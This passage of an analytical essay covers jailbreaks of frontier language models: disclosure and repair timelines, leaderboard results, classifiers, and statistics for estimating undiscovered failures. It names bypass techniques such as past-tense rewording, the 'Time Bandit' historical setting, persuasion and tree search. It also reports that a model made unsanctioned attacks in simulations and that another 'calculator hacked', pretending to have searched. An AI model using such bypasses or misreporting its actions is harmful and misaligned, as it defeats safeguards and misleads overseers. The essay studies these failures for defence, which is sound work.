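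These results depend heavily on how value grows. If the value of a jailbreak doubled whenever capabilities did, the expected value would be 2^(Δ/*τ* − Δ/*h*). An attacker with a half-life of six months would then always gain by waiting longer, and so would never use the jailbreak. According to the essay, value might grow faster than it assumes, or might level off. Nobody has measured how value grows, and a model that can complete a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to a criminal.

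The calculation works poorly for simple failures, because other people can soon find the same words. In a hypothetical example, someone else discovers a three-word bypass every two months on average, half of these people report it, and the developer fixes it promptly after the first report. The bypass then lasts four months on average, slightly less than the doubling time, so the attacker has no reason to wait. Rediscovery can be faster in practice. Several researchers found ChatGPT's repeated-word trick within about a month of when Nasr first saw it.

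The formula also assumes that a jailbreak loses all its value once it is used. That is reasonable for an elaborate attack that leaves obvious traces in a company's logs. But a plain request looks like ordinary traffic, so an attacker could probably use it today and again on next year's model. Attackers also have no reason to save a failure that developers leave unrepaired after publication, because it will still work after they use it.

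Saving attacks for later use is therefore more plausible for the sophisticated attacks that the essay mostly focuses on, such as software that splits a harmful task among several AI agents. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence. If so, tests based on known attacks overstate the strength of safeguards.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

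In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but declined to publish it, citing fear of further model bans. A month earlier, US government restrictions had taken Fable 5 offline over a far narrower finding. Jailbreakers and other users who want to keep using a model have good reason to fear such a response.

The episode suggests that severe punishment can discourage publication, but the evidence is weak because it concerns one person and nobody can check a jailbreak that remains secret. Announcing a jailbreak also attracts attention and takes little effort. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had already denied in June that Pliny's demonstration on Fable 5 got past the most important safeguards.

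Someone who fears a ban has a reason not to publish a failure, but could still report it privately to the developer. Even that may now seem risky, because when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify the government whenever it identified a significant jailbreak. Officials need that information to judge the danger, but a finder who expects them to overreact may prefer to tell nobody.

Publicity also helped in June. Anthropic trained a new classifier within about three weeks, opened the HackerOne channel, and began setting up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. David Kuszmar, an independent researcher who tried to contact OpenAI about a jailbreak in late 2024, got much less attention. Publicity seems to speed up repair, and the harm comes from a response so severe that people who find failures stop talking about them. A shared severity scale could help if governments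 used it to say in advance which findings would lead to restrictions.

### Dates from five cases

Five failures have enough of a public record to compare, although most of the records have gaps.

| Failure | First model known or assumed to have it | First known finding | Report to developer | Publication | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 (assumed) | 11 July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | Date unknown, and incomplete at publication |
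| Past tense | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 version | April 2024, in a longer trick | Unknown | July 2024 | Still worked on GPT-5 in November 2026 |
| Time Bandit | GPT-4o, May 2024 | November 2024 | Unknown | January 2025 | Unknown, but after publication |
| "Fix this code" | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | By 11 June 2026 | 9 to 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| "See the below" | Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | Unknown | July 2026 | Unknown; one user mentioned a patch |

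Kuszmar found Time Bandit. According to SC Media, GPT-4o had trouble tracking what period it was in, and a user who set a conversation in the past and kept it there could get the model to discuss modern malware or weapons. Settings in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries worked best. The method took more than one message, so it is a borderline case of a simple failure, but it required no technical skill and worked without an account.

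After failing to reach OpenAI directly, Kuszmar reported the jailbreak through the coordinating centre CERT/CC. Disclosure took between one and three months, part of which Kuszmar spent looking for someone at OpenAI to tell. In a statement to CERT/CC, OpenAI thanked Kuszmar and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust. On the day of publication, journalists at BleepingComputer could still use the jailbreak. ChatGPT removed their prompts from the screen but still answered them, so a safeguard had apparently detected the requests but not stopped the answers.

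Kuszmar found Time Bandit about four months after past-tense rewording became public. Both make a dangerous question look like a question about history, although Kuszmar attributed Time Bandit to the model confusing one period with another. If OpenAI had offered a bounty for jailbreaks, it would have had to decide whether Time Bandit was a new flaw or a duplicate. The similarity suggests that OpenAI had not dealt with the general weakness after past-tense rewording was published.

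The lags differ mainly because finders and developers behaved differently. Nasr's team took 50 days to understand and report the repeated-word failure, then waited 90 more before publishing. Amazon's researchers reported theirs within three days of Fable 5's release, and Anthropic could not bring the model back without satisfying the government. The past-tense weakness had no comparable deadline, and it still worked on GPT-5, which OpenAI released about 13 months after the paper on it appeared.

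Repair dates are the hardest to establish. A software company usually gives a corrected program a new version number, but an AI company can change a classifier or a model's standing instructions without announcing it. Outsiders notice only that a prompt has stopped working for them. Five cases are also too few to estimate a typical lag, and failures that attract publicity are more likely to have dated records.

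### Why repair is slow or partial

An engineer who receives a report first has to reproduce the failure. Brown and Jaycox note that even a clear report with a video is sometimes not enough to do this. Closely related models can react differently to the same request, and further training can make a fault disappear and later return. A model may also give different answers under identical conditions. When Google's staff can't reproduce a failure, they cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs only about once in a hundred tries.

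If a prompt causes a failure 1 per cent of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The engineer needs 299 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. After a repair, a tester needs about 300 refusals in a row to be reasonably sure that the prompt now causes the failure less than 1 per cent of the time.

Companies limit the work of checking reports by accepting only failures that occur often enough. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack another person's agent only if they succeed at least half the time. An engineer who tries such an attack five times has about a 97 per cent chance of seeing it work. The rule saves staff time, but it excludes attacks that succeed once in twenty tries, which an attacker can repeat until one works.

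In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products, and only about one in six led to a fix or other protective measure. The rate was similar in its other bounty programmes, so low rates are not unique to AI. Jailbreaks were outside the programme's scope, so we can infer little from this figure about how often Google acts on reports of those.

A second obstacle is that the same failure may affect several companies. Landymore's *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* mentions one jailbreak that worked on models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Someone who finds such a flaw has to contact each company and follow its rules. The company that sells the product may not be the one that can fix it. Microsoft, for example, asks people to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but a Copilot user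 may not know which company's model or filter caused the problem.

Confidentiality rules can make it harder to warn other companies about a shared flaw. Anthropic promises in its public bounty never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. However, participants in its universal-jailbreak programme may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without consent. A participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model therefore appears to need Anthropic's permission to warn that competitor. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass a report to several companies, but cannot make them fix anything.

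Even when an engineer knows how to block a failure, the fix may also block too many legitimate requests. This happened in both the past-tense experiment and the repair of Fable 5. Simple failures are especially prone to this problem because legitimate users type much the same words. Suppose a coding assistant receives a million requests a day, and ten of them attempt a particular jailbreak. A new classifier that catches all ten but also blocks one in a thousand legitimate requests would refuse about 1,000 legitimate requests a day. That may be worthwhile if the ten attempts could lead to serious attacks, but not if the attackers can get the same help from another model.

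Repairs also don't reach every copy of a model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep running the old version on their own computers, where the developer has no classifier to update.

### Public and still working

Landymore reports that in 2025 Michael Fire, Lior Rokach and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found that a published jailbreak more than seven months old still worked on many of the leading models. The researchers had contacted the developers and called the response "underwhelming". Some companies did not answer, and others replied that jailbreaks were outside their bounty programmes.

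This evidence is not enough to support Landymore's conclusion that the companies don't care. When a company replies that a report is out of scope, it is declining to pay, but its engineers may still work on the problem. The account also gives no success rates for individual models, so it does not show whether some developers had made the jailbreak less reliable. But the replies match the companies' published rules, and someone who receives one has little reason to send another report.

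Landymore quotes Peter Garraghan, an AI security expert at Lancaster University, who wants organisations to treat language models like any other critical software, with rigorous security testing and continuous red-teaming. Brown and Jaycox doubt that anyone can prevent all jailbreaks, which is a fair objection to demanding complete protection. But that doubt does less to excuse leaving one published jailbreak in place for seven months, because the developer already has the exact prompt and can test every new model against it before release.

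## Whether newer models have fewer simple failures

Familiar jailbreaks should gradually stop working if developers test each new model against them. Most have stopped working on models from the companies that have invested most in safeguards, but this protection covers some harms much better than others. Much of it also comes from classifiers around the model, so the model itself may have as many simple failures as before.

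### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers AISI's work since November 2023. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but its experts needed much longer to find them in some newer systems.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and just over seven hours in the newer one. Getting a single toxic answer from a model did not count as a universal jailbreak.

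Part of this 40-fold rise arises because the testers broke the older model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes measure how long it took to apply it. The seven hours presumably include searching for a new attack. The rise is still progress on simple failures, because anyone could have copied the attack that broke the older model. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the rise as one "between model generations", which is too broad for a comparison of two models on one kind of harm. Davies also calls expert time a rough measure.

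### 1,500 fixed attacks on four models

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard compared several companies' models on the same test. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, false authority and encodings, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone could find some of the techniques in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Each attack wrapped the harmful request in fixed text, sometimes with a fixed follow-up message, so using a finished attack takes no skill.

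The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. It repeated this with 24 more requests, then ran the remaining attacks on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of a domain's requests. For each success, three automated graders all had to judge that the answer complied, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. Compared with human verdicts on 600 answers, the graders wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 24 per cent of the real ones. The counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

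No attack qualified against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 qualified against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 qualified against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Random search cost an average of $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

The table gives a more careful estimate, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the effort of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. It also shows the share of harmful requests without a jailbreak that a filter blocked before the model could answer.

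| Domain | Fable 5, blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost to jailbreak | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | None found | 82% | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
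| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Gemini and Grok resisted random attacks only in biology, the one domain where their filters blocked most plain requests. Newer versions did not always do better. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains.

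The 75 per cent threshold leaves out many simple failures. In 2024, a single past-tense rewording succeeded on 57 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, which is below the threshold. A model can therefore have no universal jailbreaks in this test and still have many narrow failures of the "fix this code" kind. The team also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, because they cost too much to run on this scale. Such attacks can succeed where fixed ones fail. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one automated search got between 92 and 100 per cent of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers on three earlier Claude models.

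### Old disguises and plain persuasion

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) covered a much wider range of harms. This is the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 mentioned earlier, and Franco later added Fable 5.1 to it. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, privacy, fraud, hacking and bad medical advice. A break counted only if at least four of the five judges, which were language models from different companies, found the answer harmful.

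The fixed disguises included encodings, ciphers, role-play and a request presented as an encyclopaedia article. They worked in fewer than 0.2 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, whereas the jailbreak prompts that people shared online in 2023 had worked 68.5 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5. The requests and judges were different, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. This is the clearest evidence that this kind of simple failure has almost disappeared, at least from Anthropic's models.

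Persuading a model still works better than disguising the request. Franco tried the single persuasive rewriting described earlier and also a tree search, in which a language model writes several versions of a request, reads the replies and develops the most promising versions.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of one persuasive message | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success of tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
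| Attempts that got any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The newest model did worst on every measure of success. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference. He is more certain of the direction of the change than of its size. Many of these failures also took little searching to find. About half of the successful tree searches on Fable 5 succeeded at the first step.

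Fable 5 gave no reply to 44 per cent of attempts. When it did reply, the tree-search attack worked about as often as it did on Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage against this attack came from the missing replies. Its advantage against persuasion did not come from missing replies.

### Some harms get much less protection

Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful content. Davies attributes the difference to companies' deliberate investment in a few subjects. This uneven investment also explains why a model can look robust in its system card while people on social media post its toxic answers soon after release. It makes sense for companies to prioritize biological misuse, since a biological weapon could kill a great many people. But fraud, harassment and manipulation are far more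 common and get weaker protection.

The subjects on which models fail also change from one model to the next. When Franco combined persuasion with tree search, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 27 per cent of attempts on phishing and ransomware, but the two Fable models gave almost none. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 46 per cent of attempts on psychological manipulation. Fable 5, the most robust of the three overall, was the worst on misinformation, at 22 per cent. A company that tests a new model only on the subjects where the previous one failed would miss new weaknesses in other subjects.

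Differences between companies can be just as large. Davies mentions about 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and five hours for another's. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that November. It complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4 per cent when the testers used one short, fixed text of a long-known type. A test that used only direct requests would have found almost no failures.

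The result matters more because the model's weights are public. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a developer cannot patch copies already in circulation.

### Why capability does not close the gaps

More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks in a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. Davies, who recalls that people in the field once hoped more capable models would see through a disguise, compared how well each model resisted the contestants with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. R² was 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. The corresponding correlation is 0.31, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

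Davies concludes that the large gains came mainly from targeted work, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training. The data fit this conclusion but don't prove it. GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, as Davies acknowledges, and comparing different companies' models can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of other differences between them.

An index from the security company F5 Labs (2026) shows a similar pattern. In July, the latest flagship models had average performance scores between roughly 38 and 53 per cent, while their security scores ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.7 scored 93 in F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Such a large jump within a few versions looks more like the result of targeted work than of a general gain in ability.

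Capability helps so little partly because a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Timm and colleagues asked each of the four models whether a responsible assistant should refuse the 360 requests in their test, and counted any refusal to give a rating as a judgement that the request was harmful. Grok 4.5 classed 359 as harmful, and the other three models classed all 360 as harmful. Yet hundreds of fixed texts got Grok to answer these requests. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that greater capability can even add failures.

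### What reasoning changes

Timm and colleagues say that a model is generally harder to jailbreak when it reasons longer before answering, because it has more chance to detect that a prompt is manipulative. The developer can also screen the written reasoning with a monitor, which may catch a harmful answer before it appears, even if the answer itself is in code.

Reasoning does not guarantee that a model will refuse a harmful request. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 ran at their highest reasoning levels in FAR.AI's test, and their safeguards still failed. OpenAI's o1 models often identified a request phrased in the past tense as potentially harmful and answered anyway. More reasoning would not have helped in those cases unless training had led the models to a different conclusion.

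Reasoning can also make a successful jailbreak more useful to an attacker. Zhu and colleagues measured how much worse Claude models did on science benchmarks when the questions came inside one of 28 jailbreaks. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its normal performance on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7 per cent. A newer model may therefore have fewer failures than an older one but give better answers to an attacker who finds a failure.

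### Fewer failures, or failures that a classifier catches

A jailbreak attempt can fail because the model refuses or because a separate classifier blocks the exchange, but only a refusal is evidence about the model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 trick questions and a classifier blocks 48 of those answers, so an outside tester records two failures. If the next model gives harmful answers to 80 of the questions and a better classifier blocks 79, the tester records only one failure, because the system as a whole has become safer even though the model is worse.

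Most of the studies measure the whole system rather than the model alone. AISI's timings include the classifiers, and Davies gives them part of the credit. In FAR.AI's test of Fable 5, filters blocked every plain request before the model could answer, so the good result is evidence about Anthropic's filters but almost no evidence about the model. FAR.AI ran this test in mid-July, two weeks after Anthropic released its stronger hacking classifier.

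The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Filters blocked only about 1 per cent of plain chemical requests, yet the model answered none of the 72, even with ten tries at each, and no jailbreak worked reliably in that domain. The model's own refusals probably explain much of this, though filters may have blocked the disguised requests more often than the plain ones.

Franco's study does not model output filters or the other safeguards of a finished product, but Anthropic's classifiers may have caused some of Fable 5's missing replies. The success rates among attempts that received a reply are therefore the best available guide to the models themselves. These rates suggest that Fable 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at resisting persuasion but no better at resisting a search, and that Fable 5.1 was worse than both.

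A tester can measure a model alone only if the developer switches the classifiers off. OpenAI's hacking classifiers were off when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AISI gave the model a simulated security exercise and looked for unauthorised attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The result shows that a newer model's own behaviour can get worse in a way that its classifiers might hide from outsiders, although this was not a jailbreak test.

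Classifiers also cover only the subjects a company builds them for. A classifier built to detect content about biological weapons will not detect a glitch token or a flattering answer to someone in distress. When a classifier catches a failure, outside researchers cannot find and report it. The failure remains in the model and can reappear if the company changes the classifier or gives some customers access with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

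## Estimating how many simple failures remain

Besides the failures that a classifier hides from outsiders, a model may have others that nobody has triggered, recognised or reported. Testers cannot count these directly, except in special cases such as glitch tokens, where they can try the whole vocabulary. Ecologists and codebreakers have long used methods for estimating what they have not yet seen, and in principle these methods also work on failure reports and test results.

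### The number of failures and the chance of hitting one

An estimate of how many failures remain can refer to the number of distinct failures in a model or to the chance that a given use triggers one. Suppose model A has ten failures, each occurring once in 1,000 conversations, and model B has a million, each occurring once in a trillion. Model B has 100,000 times as many failures, but its users encounter one once in a million conversations, compared with once in a hundred for model A.

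For ordinary users, the chance of triggering a failure matters more than the number of failures. The number matters to attackers, who choose what to type. A failure that nobody would trigger by accident is as useful to them as a common one, provided they can find it. The number also matters to the developer, because repairing ten failures would remove all of model A's failures but leave model B almost unchanged.

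### Overlap between two teams

To estimate the size of an animal population, a biologist can catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch already carry a mark. This method is called *capture–recapture*. For failures, two teams test the same model separately. Say one team finds 20 failures and the other 15, with 5 in common. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's failures. If it has also found a quarter of all failures, its 15 are a quarter of the total, which is

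*N* = (20 × 15)/5 = 60.

The teams have found 30 distinct failures between them, so about 30 of the estimated 60 remain. The estimate is rough, since an overlap of 3 failures would have put the total at 100 and an overlap of 8 would have put it at about 38.

The formula works if the two teams' finds are independent and all failures are about equally easy to find. But red-teamers read the same papers and know the same tricks. Suppose the model has 600 failures, only 60 of which would occur to a typical red-teamer. If one team finds a third of those 60 and the other finds a quarter, they again find 20 and 15, with about 5 in common, and the estimate is still 60. That is the number of failures such teams can find, but it leaves out the other 540. A failure triggered by a plain wording that experts have overlooked for years is probably among the 540.

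Dividing up the work causes the opposite error. If one team tests only rare languages and the other only computer code, they will find few of the same failures and the estimate will be far too high. For the same reason, RAND's low rediscovery rate for software flaws, 5.7 per cent a year, could mean that very many flaws remain or only that the finders looked in different places.

### Failures reported only once

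Another method, *Good–Turing estimation*, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a developer has 100 reports, and 25 of them each describe a failure that appears in no other report. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new failure is 25/100.

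If we set aside one of the 100 reports at random, there is a one-in-four chance that it describes a failure absent from the other 99. The 101st report has about the same chance of describing a failure absent from the first 100, so the share of later reports that describe new failures should start at about a quarter and fall as reports accumulate. We can't tell from this share how many failures are left, because the new reports could come from ten remaining failures or ten million.

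The estimate also depends on what counts as one failure, and there is no agreed definition. Two engineers can apply the formula correctly to the same 100 reports and get very different results. One who treats every wording as a separate failure may find 90 reports that match no other, and expect 90 per cent of further reports to be new, while one who groups the reports by suspected cause may find only five, and expect 5 per cent.

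Evidence from small open models shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a separate failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, with no attempt at trickery, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. One could count that rewording as a new failure, or say that the model has a single weakness on this subject that some wordings expose far more than others.

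The reports that reach a developer are also a biased sample. When a jailbreak spreads online, many people report the same failure, which makes it look as if few remain undiscovered. If a bounty pays only the first finder, people have no reason to report a failure they know someone else has already reported. Nearly every report then describes a new failure, which makes the number still undiscovered look large.

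### Tests that find nothing

A tester who has seen no failures can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. If a model fails at random with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.1 per cent, or a million failures in a billion uses. The tester would need about three billion clean tests to show with the same confidence that the model fails at most once per billion uses.

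These figures are correct only if the judge recognises every failure. The graders in FAR.AI's leaderboard missed 24 per cent of real jailbreaks, and with such graders the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1 to 0.13 per cent. The tests must also be a random sample of real use, which is a far bigger problem. The calculation doesn't account for kinds of request that are missing from the set, and neither does the margin of error on Anthropic's fixed requests.

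Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. The paper compares a risky model, which fails at rate *p*, with a safer one that fails half as often. The probability of a clean result from the risky model, divided by the probability from the safer one, is

Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

A value near 1 means the result is hardly evidence. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1 per cent, Λ for a clean result on all 520 is 0.07, so that result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, Λ is 0.77 and the tester has learned very little. For a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests would shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

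Choosing better tests helps more than adding prompts. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would break a risky model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If one such campaign fails to break the model, the tester learns as much as from about 4,400 prompts that reveal no problem when testing for a one-in-a-thousand failure. These percentages are illustrative. To measure them for a real campaign, testers would have to run it on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

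### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, then compared the forecast with the actual rate. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 series releases.

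When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, the replay was right 92 per cent of the time and OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts was right 54 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that hand-picked prompts are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use.

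The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model would have been about as accurate overall. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product, which engineers may be able to remove.

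Replaying conversations also shows how rare a failure can be before a large sample misses it. The study set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent, and the rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 conversations with no failures. On a service with a billion conversations a day, a failure just below that threshold would occur almost 30,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but an attacker who knows the right words can trigger it at will.

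The researchers also had an automated system search the replies for misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They established after GPT-5.1's release that this search would have found calculator hacking beforehand. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is fairly common, so the search might still miss rarer failures. The data left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that uses the model through the API.

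### Forecasting from near misses

A test can be informative even if every answer was safe, because some prompts came closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used these near misses to forecast failures among far more prompts than they had tested.

Researchers first measure each prompt's *elicitation probability p*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They convert this into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out very small probabilities. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 10,000 or 100,000 should exceed.

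On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln *p* for the most dangerous prompt by the same factor, which is two in this invented example.

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the most dangerous | Chance that it produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 | Forecast |
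| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that 100,000 prompts will include one that triggers a failure about once in seven tries.

The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent across all the sizes and models tested. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those of a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72 per cent of the time. To save computing, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted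 whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time in three out of four cases.

In these tests, a language model had written both the evaluation prompts and the larger set in the same way. Prompts from real users vary more. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

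They explain that the highest scores may come from a rare kind of prompt missing from the small test, in which case the line describes only the common kinds. This is a serious weakness for estimating undiscovered simple failures, many of which come from unusual wordings that nobody thought to test. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst cases lie closer to the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 and 60, but they tested only kinds of prompt that the training had covered.

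Someone also has to name the behaviour before anyone can forecast it. The method cannot count failures of a kind that nobody is measuring.

The method needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring them directly means asking the same question thousands of times. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered a model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, collected answers from it, and gave each harmful answer *x* the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), where *P* is the answer's probability under the normal model and *Q* is its probability under the unsafe version. The average of these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the normal model would answer harmfully. The technique requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

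Their slower checks show how much a single attempt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 plainly worded harmful questions when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 random attempts per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. Some of that increase may come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63 per cent of the questions even if every answer were harmless. But the actual judge flagged only 18 per cent for Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of Llama's result.

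### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also tried to estimate probabilities so small that ordinary sampling would almost never show the event. They fed random sequences of tokens, such as scraps of Python code or Spanish, to three tiny models with one, two and four layers. They then estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens whose true probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

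One approach searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected for the search with weights like those of Angell and colleagues. The other used only the model's internal signals on ordinary inputs. It split each signal into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs gave about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. Its estimate was the share of these combinations that would produce the token. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and the input search was the more accurate of the two.

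Wu and Hilton were still interested in recombining signals because the method doesn't require anyone to find an input that triggers the failure, so it could in principle warn of a failure that every tester had missed. But their random inputs were much simpler than real text, and a single token is very different from a harmful answer.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested the same three models. The search methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining signals tended to overestimate. The paper's own method approaches the rare event in stages. For example, nine successive steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse,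 recombining signals did better because its estimates tend to be high. A developer looking for dangerous failures might prefer estimates that are too high, since a false zero would end the search too soon. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods works for a large chat model's harmful answers.

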